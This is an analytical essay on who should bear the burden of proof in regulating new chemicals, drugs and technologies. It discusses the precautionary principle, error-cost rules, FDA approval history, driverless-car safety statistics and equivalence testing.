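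REACH also shifts less of the burden to companies than its slogan suggests. Registration mostly imposes a burden of production, since the company does not have to convince anyone that the substance is safe. Officials who want to restrict a registered substance generally still have to show that the risk is unacceptable. The burden of persuasion moves to companies only for especially worrying substances on a separate list, which had 59 entries in 2022. To keep using one of these after a set date, a company has to apply for permission and show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

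The difference affects the quality of the evidence, because a company that only has to file a study can file a small one that is unlikely to detect anything. It has a reason to make the study large enough to be informative if it loses when the regulator remains unconvinced.

### Who pays, who tests and who judges

Testing a product costs about the same whether it sells in small or large quantities. If the tests for a solvent cost $3 million, a company that expects to sell 30 million kilograms can recover the money by charging 10 cents more per kilogram, while one that expects to sell 300,000 kilograms would have to charge $10 more. The burden of proof may therefore protect large, established companies from small competitors. It can also keep people using a dangerous old chemical if the law requires proof of safety only for new ones. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association told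 the Senate hearing that his industry depends on new chemicals, typically in low volumes, and asked for rules that take actual exposure into account.

Parisi and Frezza compare the burden of proof to a tax on the activity of whoever carries it. Such a tax can be useful if the activity endangers other people and the company would otherwise do too much of it. But a testing requirement costs small producers much more per kilogram, whether or not their products are more dangerous. Regulators can reduce this problem without presuming that a small company's solvent is safe. They can require fewer tests where few people will be exposed, which REACH does roughly by basing its requirements on quantity. They can also let companies that sell the same substance share the cost of testing it, and ask for the same evidence about old chemicals as about new ones.

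Another objection is that evidence from an interested party is unreliable. Shrader-Frechette herself warns that assessors with close ties to a technology tend to underestimate its dangers, and she criticizes the steel industry's assessment as self-serving. Yet if developers have to prove safety, regulators will receive much more evidence from such assessors.

Selective reporting can badly mislead a regulator who knows only about the successful tests. Suppose a harmful product has a 20 percent chance of passing a particular test by luck. If the company runs the test five times and submits only the best result, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, chance of having at least one pass to submit.

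The solution is to leave the burden of proof with the company but take away its control over the testing. The company could pay a fee, the regulator could choose the laboratory, and the laboratory could register each study before starting it and report every result to both the company and the regulator. If the results were inconclusive, the decision would still go against the company. Independent testers need enough money to test on a large scale. Wagner notes that by 1987 the American government had run animal cancer studies on only 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated, and that its testing budget was shrinking. Revenue from fees would grow with the number of products manufacturers wanted to sell. Independence would not guarantee good tests, however. The National Research Council judged 57 of a sample of 170 tests on industrial chemicals inadequate, and poor design can make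 a test inadequate, as can bias.

The company should not be the final judge of the evidence either, because a burden of proof has little force if the company can decide for itself that it has met it. Regulators are not necessarily impartial. The Michigan officials who denied the farmers' reports had not sold the contaminated feed, but the public still needed someone outside the agency who could see the evidence and challenge them.

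The most basic objection is that being able to pay for proof does not create a duty to provide it. A billionaire who lives near the solvent factory could easily afford the tests, but nobody thinks she has to prove that the solvent is safe. The standard also should not be lower for developers with less money, because the same solvent is equally dangerous to the workers who breathe it whether a poor inventor or a rich company sells it.

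I think the objection succeeds against the claim that wealth alone justifies the burden. The company's wealth is a reason for it to pay for the tests, and its knowledge of the product is a reason for it to share what it knows. Neither settles who should lose if the tests are inconclusive. The company has a special responsibility in that case because it decides whether to create the danger, profits from doing so, and might otherwise choose not to investigate. The poor inventor makes the same decision and may have the same reason not to investigate, so she should carry the same burden, even if the government pays for her tests.

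## When the burden applies and what follows if nobody can meet it

If anyone could impose the burden of proof by imagining a harm, no developer, however well funded, could sell anything. A regulator therefore needs a test for when the burden applies, one that separates threats worth investigating from idle fears. It also needs a default decision for when the evidence is inconclusive, because a developer may study a credible threat for years and still be unable to say whether the harm is real.

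### What should set off the burden

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) describes an imaginary food coloring that gives each consumer a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of cancer over 70 years. If all eight billion people alive ate it for that long, the chance of even one extra case would be less than one in a billion. A regulator who acted on every possible harm would still have to ban it, because cancer is serious and food would look almost as tasty without the coloring.

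Sandin and colleagues found no authoritative version of the precautionary principle that goes this far. They suggest that regulators either require a certain level of evidence or ignore risks below a *de minimis* level, a probability too small to matter. To ignore a risk on this basis, a regulator only needs to know that its probability is below the cutoff, not its exact value. Choosing the cutoff is difficult. Some writers would ignore any risk that scientists cannot detect, but that could allow a coke oven that causes 50 cancers in a town. A cutoff based on probability alone also treats a small chance of one death the same as an equal chance of a million deaths.

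A regulator could instead ask for a plausible mechanism of harm. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a formulation from Steel's book under which society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to catastrophe. This lets regulators act before anyone falls ill, as with the windshield spray that resembles a known toxin. But an imaginative critic can find a mechanism for many new technologies, and a plausible mechanism is little guide to how likely the harm is. This trigger also misses harms that nobody foresaw. Boyer-Kassem cites two examples from other writers, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. Nobody had proposed a mechanism for the ozone damage when companies began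 selling chlorofluorocarbons.

Severity is a useful second requirement. Sachs includes the word "serious" in his version of the strong precautionary principle because bans and warning labels are too expensive to impose for trivial dangers. Many legal texts also accept irreversible damage as a trigger, but Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, doubts that irreversibility should be a separate one. Eating a tomato is irreversible, and people risk limbs and heirlooms when the benefits are good enough. Stone does see a difference between a car whose accelerator sticks, which the manufacturer can recall, and a genetically modified organism that keeps spreading after its release. But he thinks "the organism could do much more damage" describes that difference just as well.

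The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially harmful effect and scientists have evaluated it without being able to determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials should take a minority scientific view seriously if the scientists who hold it are credible. Requiring this evidence rules out pure speculation, but it depends on somebody having looked for the harm, which manufacturers may prefer not to do.

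### Who has to establish the trigger

An Australian case shows how a court can divide the burden of proof. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 2006), the telephone company Telstra wanted to build a mobile phone base station in Cheltenham, where coverage was poor. Some residents and the local council feared that electromagnetic energy from the station would harm people's health.

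The judge, Brian Preston, later explained the court's approach in a lecture, *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (2017). The precautionary principle applies only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. The threat must also have "reasonable scientific plausibility", which a hypothesis can have if it is rigorously formulated and at least a minority of scientists support it. If both conditions hold, the decision-maker assumes that the threat is real, and the developer has to show that it does not exist or is negligible.

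Telstra did not have to meet this burden. Its base station would comply with the safety standards by a wide margin, so the court found no threat of serious or irreversible damage. The residents' fear was sincere, but public concern counts toward the seriousness of a threat only as far as it has a rational basis.

Australian courts disagree about how likely the damage must be. Preston reports that a South Australian court took "threat" to mean a likelihood or probability, while the Supreme Court of Victoria accepted any risk that is not far-fetched or fanciful, even if it is extremely unlikely. A dam with a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing might meet the Victorian test but not the South Australian one.

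Objectors carry a burden of production under this approach, and they may be unable to meet it if nobody has studied the product. Legislators can avoid this problem by requiring proof of safety for a whole class of products in advance. For example, a new drug's maker must prove it safe even if nobody has produced evidence against it, because experience with other drugs has shown what an untested one can do. Covering a whole class also gives some protection against surprises, since the tests may reveal a harm that no critic had thought of. But it also covers many harmless products. Legislators can reduce this problem with a cheap first screening, as Sachs proposes for industrial chemicals, or with a rough proxy for danger, such as the amount of computing power used to train an AI model.

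### The presumption of liberty

Regulators could instead let people sell a technology until someone shows that it is dangerous. European law usually does this. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that consumers generally have to demonstrate the danger, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Officials applying the principle may move the burden to a particular producer, but the European Commission says that this cannot be a general rule. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts do not think the principle calls for any specific measure, such as a ban or a reversed burden of proof.

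John Stuart Mill gave the philosophical case for this default. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869) he wrote that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict liberty. *On Liberty* (1859) has the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passerby may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge only might collapse, Mill thinks the passerby should warn the man and let him decide, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

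The example supports letting a patient take an experimental drug more than letting a factory release an untested gas. The man on the bridge risks his own life, while the factory would endanger neighbors who haven't agreed to the risk. Mill treated trade as a social act within society's jurisdiction. He thought free trade was good policy, but for different reasons than those he gave for personal liberty. He would let the state require sellers of poisons to label them and record who bought them.

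In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepts a similar presumption that governments should not restrict conduct without sufficient reason. He gives special priority to a list of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and political speech, rather than to liberty as such. Selling a pesticide is not on the list, so a credible threat to other people's health could be reason enough to restrict it.

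The modern version for technology is *permissionless innovation*, a phrase the policy analyst Adam Thierer used as the title of a 2014 book. Thierer would allow experiments with new technologies and deal with problems as they appear, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. His argument is largely that nobody can foresee what people will do with a new tool, so regulators who demand answers in advance will block uses no one has thought of. The people who would have benefited don't complain, because they never find out what they lost.

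Dealing with problems as they appear requires a legal system that can do it. According to Stone, the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only if victims can identify who harmed them, bring that party to court, prove its liability and collect the money. A badly designed chainsaw meets these conditions fairly well, because the injured person knows at once what happened and who made the saw. A pollutant that comes from a dozen factories and causes cancer after 20 years does not meet them, and neither does a technology that could do more damage than its maker could ever pay for. Thierer's default is therefore much more attractive for the chainsaw than for the other two.

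Both sides of many disputes can also appeal to the presumption of liberty. A company forbidden to release its gas loses some freedom, but so do neighbors who have to breathe it or move away. If the neighbors have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, as Hansson argues, then the company is the one interfering with them.

### Paralysis and extremism

Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle, which is that "it leads in no direction at all." In the cases that matter, every option creates risks, so a principle that forbids any step that creates a risk rules out regulation, inaction and everything in between. Strict drug testing, for example, keeps dangerous drugs from patients but also delays drugs that would save them.

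Sunstein thinks so many people find the principle helpful because they see only some of the risks, and he suggests five reasons for this. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might take away and overlook what it might bring. They tend to believe that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and neglect others, such as heat waves. They concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. And they overlook the side effects of regulation.

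These biases may explain the principle's popularity, but they do not show that any particular precaution is a mistake. People also have biases against precaution. Sachs cites the legal scholar David Dana, who argues that people are reluctant to accept a sure loss now to prevent an uncertain one later, and that the principle can correct for this bias.

Stone calls a demand for prior proof that an action will cause no harm "on its face extreme" and notes that it would have stopped most technology, including electricity. It might also have stopped efforts to protect the environment. Engineers can sometimes clean up oil spills with microbes, but the microbes might escape and cause damage too. A rule that favors the environment in case of doubt can't settle whether to use them, because both the oil and the microbes threaten the environment. Stone also asks why the environment should take precedence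 over everything else. Supporters of a genetically modified rice hoped that it would prevent 500,000 cases of blindness a year, and one could just as well put the burden of proof on anyone who would reduce the food supply.

### Sachs's defense

Sachs answers that the United States has applied strong precaution for decades. Anyone who wants to sell a new pesticide, open an airport or run a hazardous waste site must first satisfy an official that it meets certain standards. All fifty states also require doctors to prove their qualifications before they treat anyone. Licensing leads to some deaths because it limits the supply of doctors. When Sachs was writing, 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health professionals, and serving them adequately would have taken more than 16,000 additional primary care physicians. Legislators were still able to choose licensing, and few people would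 say that letting anyone perform surgery is equally cautious.

Sachs answers the charge of extremism by saying that the critics have attacked the wrong principle. Sunstein's version, in *Laws of Fear*, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sachs's version requires a serious threat and leaves the standard of proof to the legislature. A developer might have to show that a product meets a fixed safety standard, or that its benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, regulators still use cost-benefit analysis, but the developer has to carry it out and loses if the result is unconvincing. Until the developer has proved its case, regulators can require warnings, protective equipment for workers or a location far from houses instead of imposing a ban.

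A precautionary rule can also account for the risks it creates. Critics often mention the insecticide DDT, because banning it could mean more deaths from malaria. A 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants restricted DDT worldwide but let governments register to keep using it against mosquitoes.

Sachs would apply strong precaution where threats are serious, lawsuits work badly and the people exposed have not consented. Unlike skydivers, who know roughly what risks they are taking, most people don't know which chemicals are in their blood. He does not want to apply strong precaution everywhere, because a natural disaster has no developer who could carry a burden of proof, and an approval system needs expert staff and can protect companies from competition.

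Sachs has shown that regulators can follow a strong precautionary rule without being paralyzed, but it is less clear that they can decide what to do from the rule alone. The negotiators exempted mosquito control because they weighed malaria against the damage from DDT, and the states license doctors because legislators judged quacks to be worse than shortages. Sunstein's objection therefore still applies to the choice of which activities need a license and how much their developers must prove. The survival of licensing also does not show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Sachs points out that the American drug industry has remained innovative under strict review, but nobody can observe which other drugs companies would have developed under looser review.

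### The error-cost rule

A regulator can work out how strict to be by comparing the two possible mistakes. Suppose a technology brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is not, and let *p* be the probability that it is unsafe. Withholding it brings 0. The expected value of deploying it is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*,

which is positive when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 1 and *L* is 99, the technology should stay off the market unless the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 percent. The rule generalizes the calculation about the handyman's ladder.

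| Hypothetical case | *B* | *L* | Deploy if the chance that it is unsafe is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new food coloring | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A cheaper industrial solvent | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A product for which both mistakes are equally bad | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The food coloring's maker has a heavy burden of proof, but the calculation doesn't assume maximin or even risk aversion. Someone who maximizes expected value will demand strong evidence of safety whenever the possible loss is much larger than the benefit. A good enough set of tests can get the coloring approved under this rule, whereas maximin would reject it at any probability of harm above zero. In the last row the presumption is reversed, and whoever wants to withhold the drug has to show that it is very probably unsafe. Strong precaution and the presumption of liberty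 can therefore both be right, for different products.

The rule also deals with paralysis, because *B* includes the harm from going without a technology. The malaria deaths an insecticide would prevent, for example, count in its favor. But *B* has to be the gain over the best available alternative, so an insecticide that works no better than treated bed nets has a small *B*, no matter how terrible malaria is.

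Homeowners usually pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss, and a society may want to do the same. In Stone's example, the owner of a $200,000 house has an expected loss of $200 a year from fire but would pay $250 to eliminate the risk. If the regulator likewise counts each loss at 1.25 times its size, the food coloring's threshold falls from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent. A moderate aversion to risk changes the burden much less than a switch to maximin would.

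The larger difficulty is estimating *p*. If experts can say only that the chance of harm is between 0.2 and 5 percent, the 1 percent threshold lies inside that range, so the calculation does not settle the matter. Stone describes cases in which scientists can predict what would happen if warming speeds itself up and what would happen if it slows itself down, but not which is more likely. As in Solum's case of the shredded files, the regulator then needs some other reason to decide who loses. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so the regulator cannot use it to answer a neighbor who bears all of *L* and gets none of *B*.

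Some supporters of precaution would reject the rule because it lets ordinary benefits make up for a chance of catastrophe. Peterson proved that such views conflict with other requirements of rational choice. As Boyer-Kassem explains, the proof starts from a minimal precautionary rule, which says that if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, one should prefer the option for which this is sufficiently less likely, as long as the chance is not negligible. Peterson adds three conditions. One must be able to rank all the options consistently, never prefer an option that does no better than another under any circumstances, and accept that a small enough reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly balances a somewhat worse prospect of ordinary benefits. No set of preferences can satisfy the minimal rule and all three conditions.

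Boyer-Kassem rejects the last condition, because calling an outcome catastrophic means that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for it. A regulator who uses the error-cost rule avoids the contradiction by rejecting the precautionary rule instead, since a large enough benefit can justify the option more likely to lead to catastrophe.

### The value of waiting

So far the regulator has had to choose between approving the technology and rejecting it for good. Often it can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a study would show for certain whether the technology is safe, and that the delay would cost an amount *c* of the benefits. If the technology is safe, waiting loses *c*. If it is unsafe, waiting avoids *L*. Deploying at once is better only if (1 − *p*) × *c* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means that

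*p* < *c* / (*c* + *L*).

This is the error-cost rule with the benefit lost to delay in place of the whole benefit. If *B* is 1, *L* is 99 and waiting for the study would lose a tenth of the benefit, the threshold for deploying at once is about 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. A product with a 0.5 percent chance of being unsafe is worth approving if the only alternative is never to approve it, but if the study is possible, it is better to do the study first.

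Irreversibility matters because it determines how much of *L* results from an early mistake. Suppose the regulator could withdraw the product as soon as the study showed it was unsafe, and that this would limit the loss to 9. The threshold for deploying at once then rises to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1 percent, and the product with a 0.5 percent chance of being unsafe can go on sale while the study continues. This is a good reason to treat Stone's recallable car differently from his spreading organism, even if both would eventually do the same damage.

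Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody learns something from it. A moratorium during which nobody does any research forgoes benefits and leaves *p* unchanged. Stone accepts that postponing the clearing of a tropical forest can be valuable, since one of its plants may turn out to be medically useful, but he points out that the benefits of using the land may be greater. Some evidence comes only from use. A side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably not show up in a trial with 3,000 people, however long the regulator waits.

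### What delay cost in American drug approval

The United States changed its default for new drugs in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Before then, Sachs notes, an application counted as approved unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an order against it. Since 1962, a company has had to wait for the agency's approval and prove that its drug is effective as well as safe.

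In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential estimate of what the law cost patients. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the demand for new drugs to estimate what patients had lost, and compared this with what they had saved by not buying ineffective ones. He concluded that the law had left patients worse off, by about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions would have.

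Critics questioned both sides of this comparison. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had not passed the same law. That suggests regulation caused a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure.

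Demand is a doubtful measure of a drug's value because patients and doctors often cannot tell whether a drug works. The FDA had experts review drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective, though people had been buying many of them for years. Peltzman may well have been right that the law had a large cost, but his figures do not show that the cost exceeded the benefit.

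The FDA has reviewed drugs faster since 1992, when drug companies began paying fees that let it hire more reviewers and the agency promised in return to decide most applications by a deadline. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe. This is fairly strong evidence that the earlier delays had caused more deaths than they prevented.

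However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported, also in 2008, that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) likewise found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. These results are compatible with Philipson's, because more reviewers can do the same work sooner, while a reviewer who is about to miss a deadline may skip some of it. A regulator can therefore reduce the harm from delay by hiring more reviewers, without shifting the burden of proof.

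### Conditional approval

Delaying approval does much more harm with some drugs than with others. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe, but would kill 3,000 people before doctors noticed if it is not, and that a two-year trial would settle the question. By the formula for waiting, immediate approval is better if the chance that the drug is unsafe is below 2,000/5,000, or 40 percent. For a hay fever tablet with the same possible danger, but benefits worth as much as saving 5 lives a year, the threshold is 10/3,010, or about 0.3 percent.

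The FDA makes a distinction of this kind. Sachs mentions its three faster routes for important new drugs, one of which is accelerated approval. Under this route, a company can start selling a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that makes a real benefit reasonably likely. Patients who cannot wait can then get the drug, but the company must still run a further trial to show that it helps patients live longer or feel better.

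The proof often arrives late or not at all. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 46 cancer treatments that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Further trials had confirmed a benefit for 20 of them. The FDA also granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

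A conditional approval needs a second default for when the evidence is still inconclusive at the deadline. If a drug's approval lapses unless the company has shown a benefit by then, the company keeps the burden of persuasion throughout. If the drug stays on sale until the agency proves that it does not work, the burden moves to the agency, and the company benefits from a slow trial. Both arrangements assume that someone can end the use. Pharmacies can stop dispensing a drug, but a regulator has no way to enforce a conditional approval of a spreading organism.

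## How much evidence is enough and what testing can show

Van den Belt argues in *Biotechnology, the US-EU dispute and the Precautionary Principle* that shifting the burden of proof to developers makes sense only if somebody also specifies the standard of proof. The French campaign group Attac wanted the precautionary principle applied to genetically modified crops until scientists had demonstrated "a total absence of risk". No experiment can demonstrate that, so the crops would have stayed off the market forever. If a regulator instead accepted a letter from the company's own chemist as proof, almost any product would pass.

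Van den Belt also worries about standards of evidence that keep changing. A 2001 European directive required companies to assess the direct, indirect, immediate and delayed effects of a modified crop. Unless officials say in advance which studies are sufficient, opponents can respond to every study by asking for another.

### How sure, and of what

Courts' standards of proof set how sure the judge must be. Civil cases are usually decided on the balance of probabilities, which means a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much more demanding, though judges generally refuse to express it as a percentage. Adelman quotes Justice John Harlan of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1970 that the choice of standard should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. The error-cost rule is based on the same idea.

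Neither standard defines "safe". *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Maertens, Golden et al., 2022) describes safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, not of all risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. One way is to set numerical limits, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further attention.

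For risks between those figures, British companies must reduce the danger as far as is reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal said in 1949, in a case about a miner's death, that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a barrier costs £1 million and would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over its lifetime. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the barrier's benefit is £400,000, and it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the cost is only 2.5 times the benefit, so a regulator who treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit would require the barrier. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer facing prosecution must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

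| Standard | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | The judge must find safety more likely than not | How much risk counts as safe |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The judge must have no reasonable doubt about safety | How much risk counts as safe |
| Numerical risk limit | The risk must be below a stated figure | How sure the judge must be that it is |
| As far as reasonably practicable | The developer must take every precaution that is not grossly disproportionate in cost | How sure the judge must be, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable |

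A complete safety standard specifies both how much risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence must be that the risk is within that limit. Proof beyond reasonable doubt that a headache pill kills fewer than one patient in ten would be inadequate, because the pill could still kill far too many people.

### What a clean record proves

Consider a computer-controlled pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the pump delivers an overdose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 treatments, and the manufacturer runs *n* treatments without an overdose. If the chance of an overdose in each treatment is *p*, the chance of a clean record is

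(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. When *n* is large, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An upper bound of 1 in 100 requires about 300 clean treatments, 1 in 10,000 about 30,000, and 1 in a million about 3 million.

Demanding more confidence adds fewer treatments than one might expect. For the limit of 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer needs about 7,000 treatments without an overdose for 50 percent confidence and 46,000 for 99 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the number of treatments by ten. At the original limit, a single overdose during the trial would raise the requirement for 95 percent confidence from 30,000 treatments to about 47,000.

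As with any significance test, 95 percent confidence does not mean that the pump has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on what engineers knew about the pump before the trial. Adelman criticizes a federal appeals court for a similar confusion in 1976, when it took a 95 percent confidence level to mean that a scientific fact is at least 95 percent certain.

Pumps that meet the limit can also fail the trial. One with a true overdose rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 treatments without an overdose. Even a pump with a tenth of the limit's overdose rate fails about a quarter of the time. The manufacturer can improve its chances with a longer trial that allows for a few failures, but it has to choose the length beforehand. If it keeps testing until the results look good, the 95 percent confidence level no longer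 holds.

### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them.

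Much of the mileage has since come from carrying passengers. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025 and nearly 200 million by February 2026. The record includes at least one fatal crash, in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the figure of 1.09 also includes deaths that were the other driver's fault. If a regulator counts one such death, the distance required rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

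The evidence on injuries is much better, because injuries are more common. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. In the company's data through September 2025, the reduction was about 90 percent. Waymo was studying its own product, though serious crashes are hard to hide. Cars that cause far fewer serious injuries very probably cause fewer deaths too, and a regulator can conclude this without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But the regulator would be inferring one kind of harm from another, and should say whether the safety standard allows that.

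A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses. They had not hit any children, so injury statistics could not have revealed the problem. Each software update also changes how the cars drive. A regulator who counts only the miles since the last update may never have enough to judge safety, but counting all the miles assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous.

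### Harms below the detection level

Sven Ove Hansson asked in the title of a 1997 toxicology paper whether we can reverse the burden of proof. One reason to doubt that we can is that a product can do serious harm that no study of its users would reveal.

Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, imagines three substances that each give cancer to 5 in every 1,000 people exposed. Substance A causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify each victim. Substance B raises the rate of leukemia from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, and substance C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. Hansson says that a study of 1,000 exposed people would detect B's effect but not C's. Such a study would probably miss B's effect too, because when 10 cases are expected, chance alone produces 15 or more about 8 percent of the time. The difference between B and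 C is clearer among 10,000 exposed people. B raises the number of leukemias from 100 to 150, which chance alone would almost never produce. C raises the number of lung cancers from 1,000 to 1,050, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in twenty.

Hansson's rule of thumb is that epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least a tenth of the normal rate. About 10 percent of people die of each of the most common fatal diseases, so a substance could kill 1 in 100 of those exposed without anyone noticing. Proposed limits for fatal risks are mostly between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. If 10 million people use a product, studies could miss as many as 100,000 deaths, compared with the 100 deaths permitted under the higher limit.

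Some experts have treated effects they cannot detect as if they did not exist. In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an American association of radiation specialists, advised against estimating radiation risk numerically below certain doses and said that zero health effects were the most likely outcome at those doses. Grandjean (2005), in *Non-precautionary aspects of toxicology*, complains that industry groups labeled inconclusive studies "negative" and read them as "no risk" instead of "no information". Studies also tend to understate harm when researchers measure exposure badly, because some heavily exposed people end up in the lightly exposed group, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

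Whether a regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer depends on what the developer has to prove. A large study can show that a substance kills fewer than 1 in 100 people. To show that it kills fewer than 1 in 100,000, the developer usually needs indirect evidence. If the regulator refuses to consider any, putting the burden on the developer effectively bans the substance.

Hansson suggests that scientists can study how a substance acts in the body to infer effects too small to detect directly, and that regulators can apply safety factors. Toxicologists have traditionally taken the highest dose that did not harm animals and divided it by 100, using a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Dividing by 100 may not be enough, because in a study of airborne particles that Grandjean cites, the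 most sensitive people reacted to doses 150 to 450 times lower than the typical person did.

*Risk and exposure assessment for toxic chemicals* (1991) recommends accepting that an effect exists only when it is significantly larger than chance would explain, and building caution into the assessment instead of changing the burden of proof. This keeps the ordinary scientific standard, and a generous safety factor can protect people very well. But a safety factor has to start from a tested dose, so it cannot protect people from a substance that nobody has studied.

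Hansson argues that officials may act on weaker evidence of danger than scientists would require for a textbook, but that both should give each study the same relative weight. According to *EFSA's toxicological assessment of aspartame*, a critique of the European Food Safety Authority's work on an artificial sweetener, the authority's experts weighed studies unevenly. The critique claims that they dismissed studies suggesting harm unless the results were statistically significant, consistent and free of any flaw, yet relied on reassuring studies with many flaws. If this is right, the experts moved the burden of proof to the sweetener's critics without announcing it.

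### Starting from the assumption of harm

*Statistical evaluation of toxicological bioassays* (Hothorn, 2014) lists proof of hazard versus proof of safety among the serious contradictions in how toxicologists use statistics. An ordinary significance test is designed to prove hazard. To prove safety, toxicologists can use equivalence testing, which makes "harmful" the null hypothesis.

In equivalence testing, the regulator first chooses a margin, the largest effect it considers negligible. Suppose the margin for a new solvent is an increase of 2 percentage points in the share of animals with tumors. Researchers expose 100 animals to the solvent and keep 100 others as controls. In each group, 10 animals develop tumors. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, and the manufacturer can report that there is no evidence of harm. But with so few animals, the 95 percent upper bound on the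 increase is about 7 percentage points. The study has not ruled out an effect more than three times the margin, so the solvent is still presumed harmful.

If the tumor rates stayed equal, the manufacturer would need about 1,220 animals in each group to bring the upper bound below 2 points. But even a harmless solvent will rarely produce exactly equal rates, so the manufacturer should plan for about 2,800 animals in each group to give such a solvent an 80 percent chance of passing. A small study now makes passing less likely, whereas under an ordinary test it makes a reassuring result more likely.

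Swapping the null hypothesis also swaps the names of the errors. Approving a harmful solvent is now the type I error, so the 5 percent limit applies to that mistake. Adelman points out that Jerzy Neyman, one of the inventors of modern significance testing, wanted people to choose the null hypothesis this way. His 1950 textbook defines the type I error as the one that is more important to avoid, and the tester picks the null hypothesis accordingly. Scientists made "no effect" the null hypothesis by habit.

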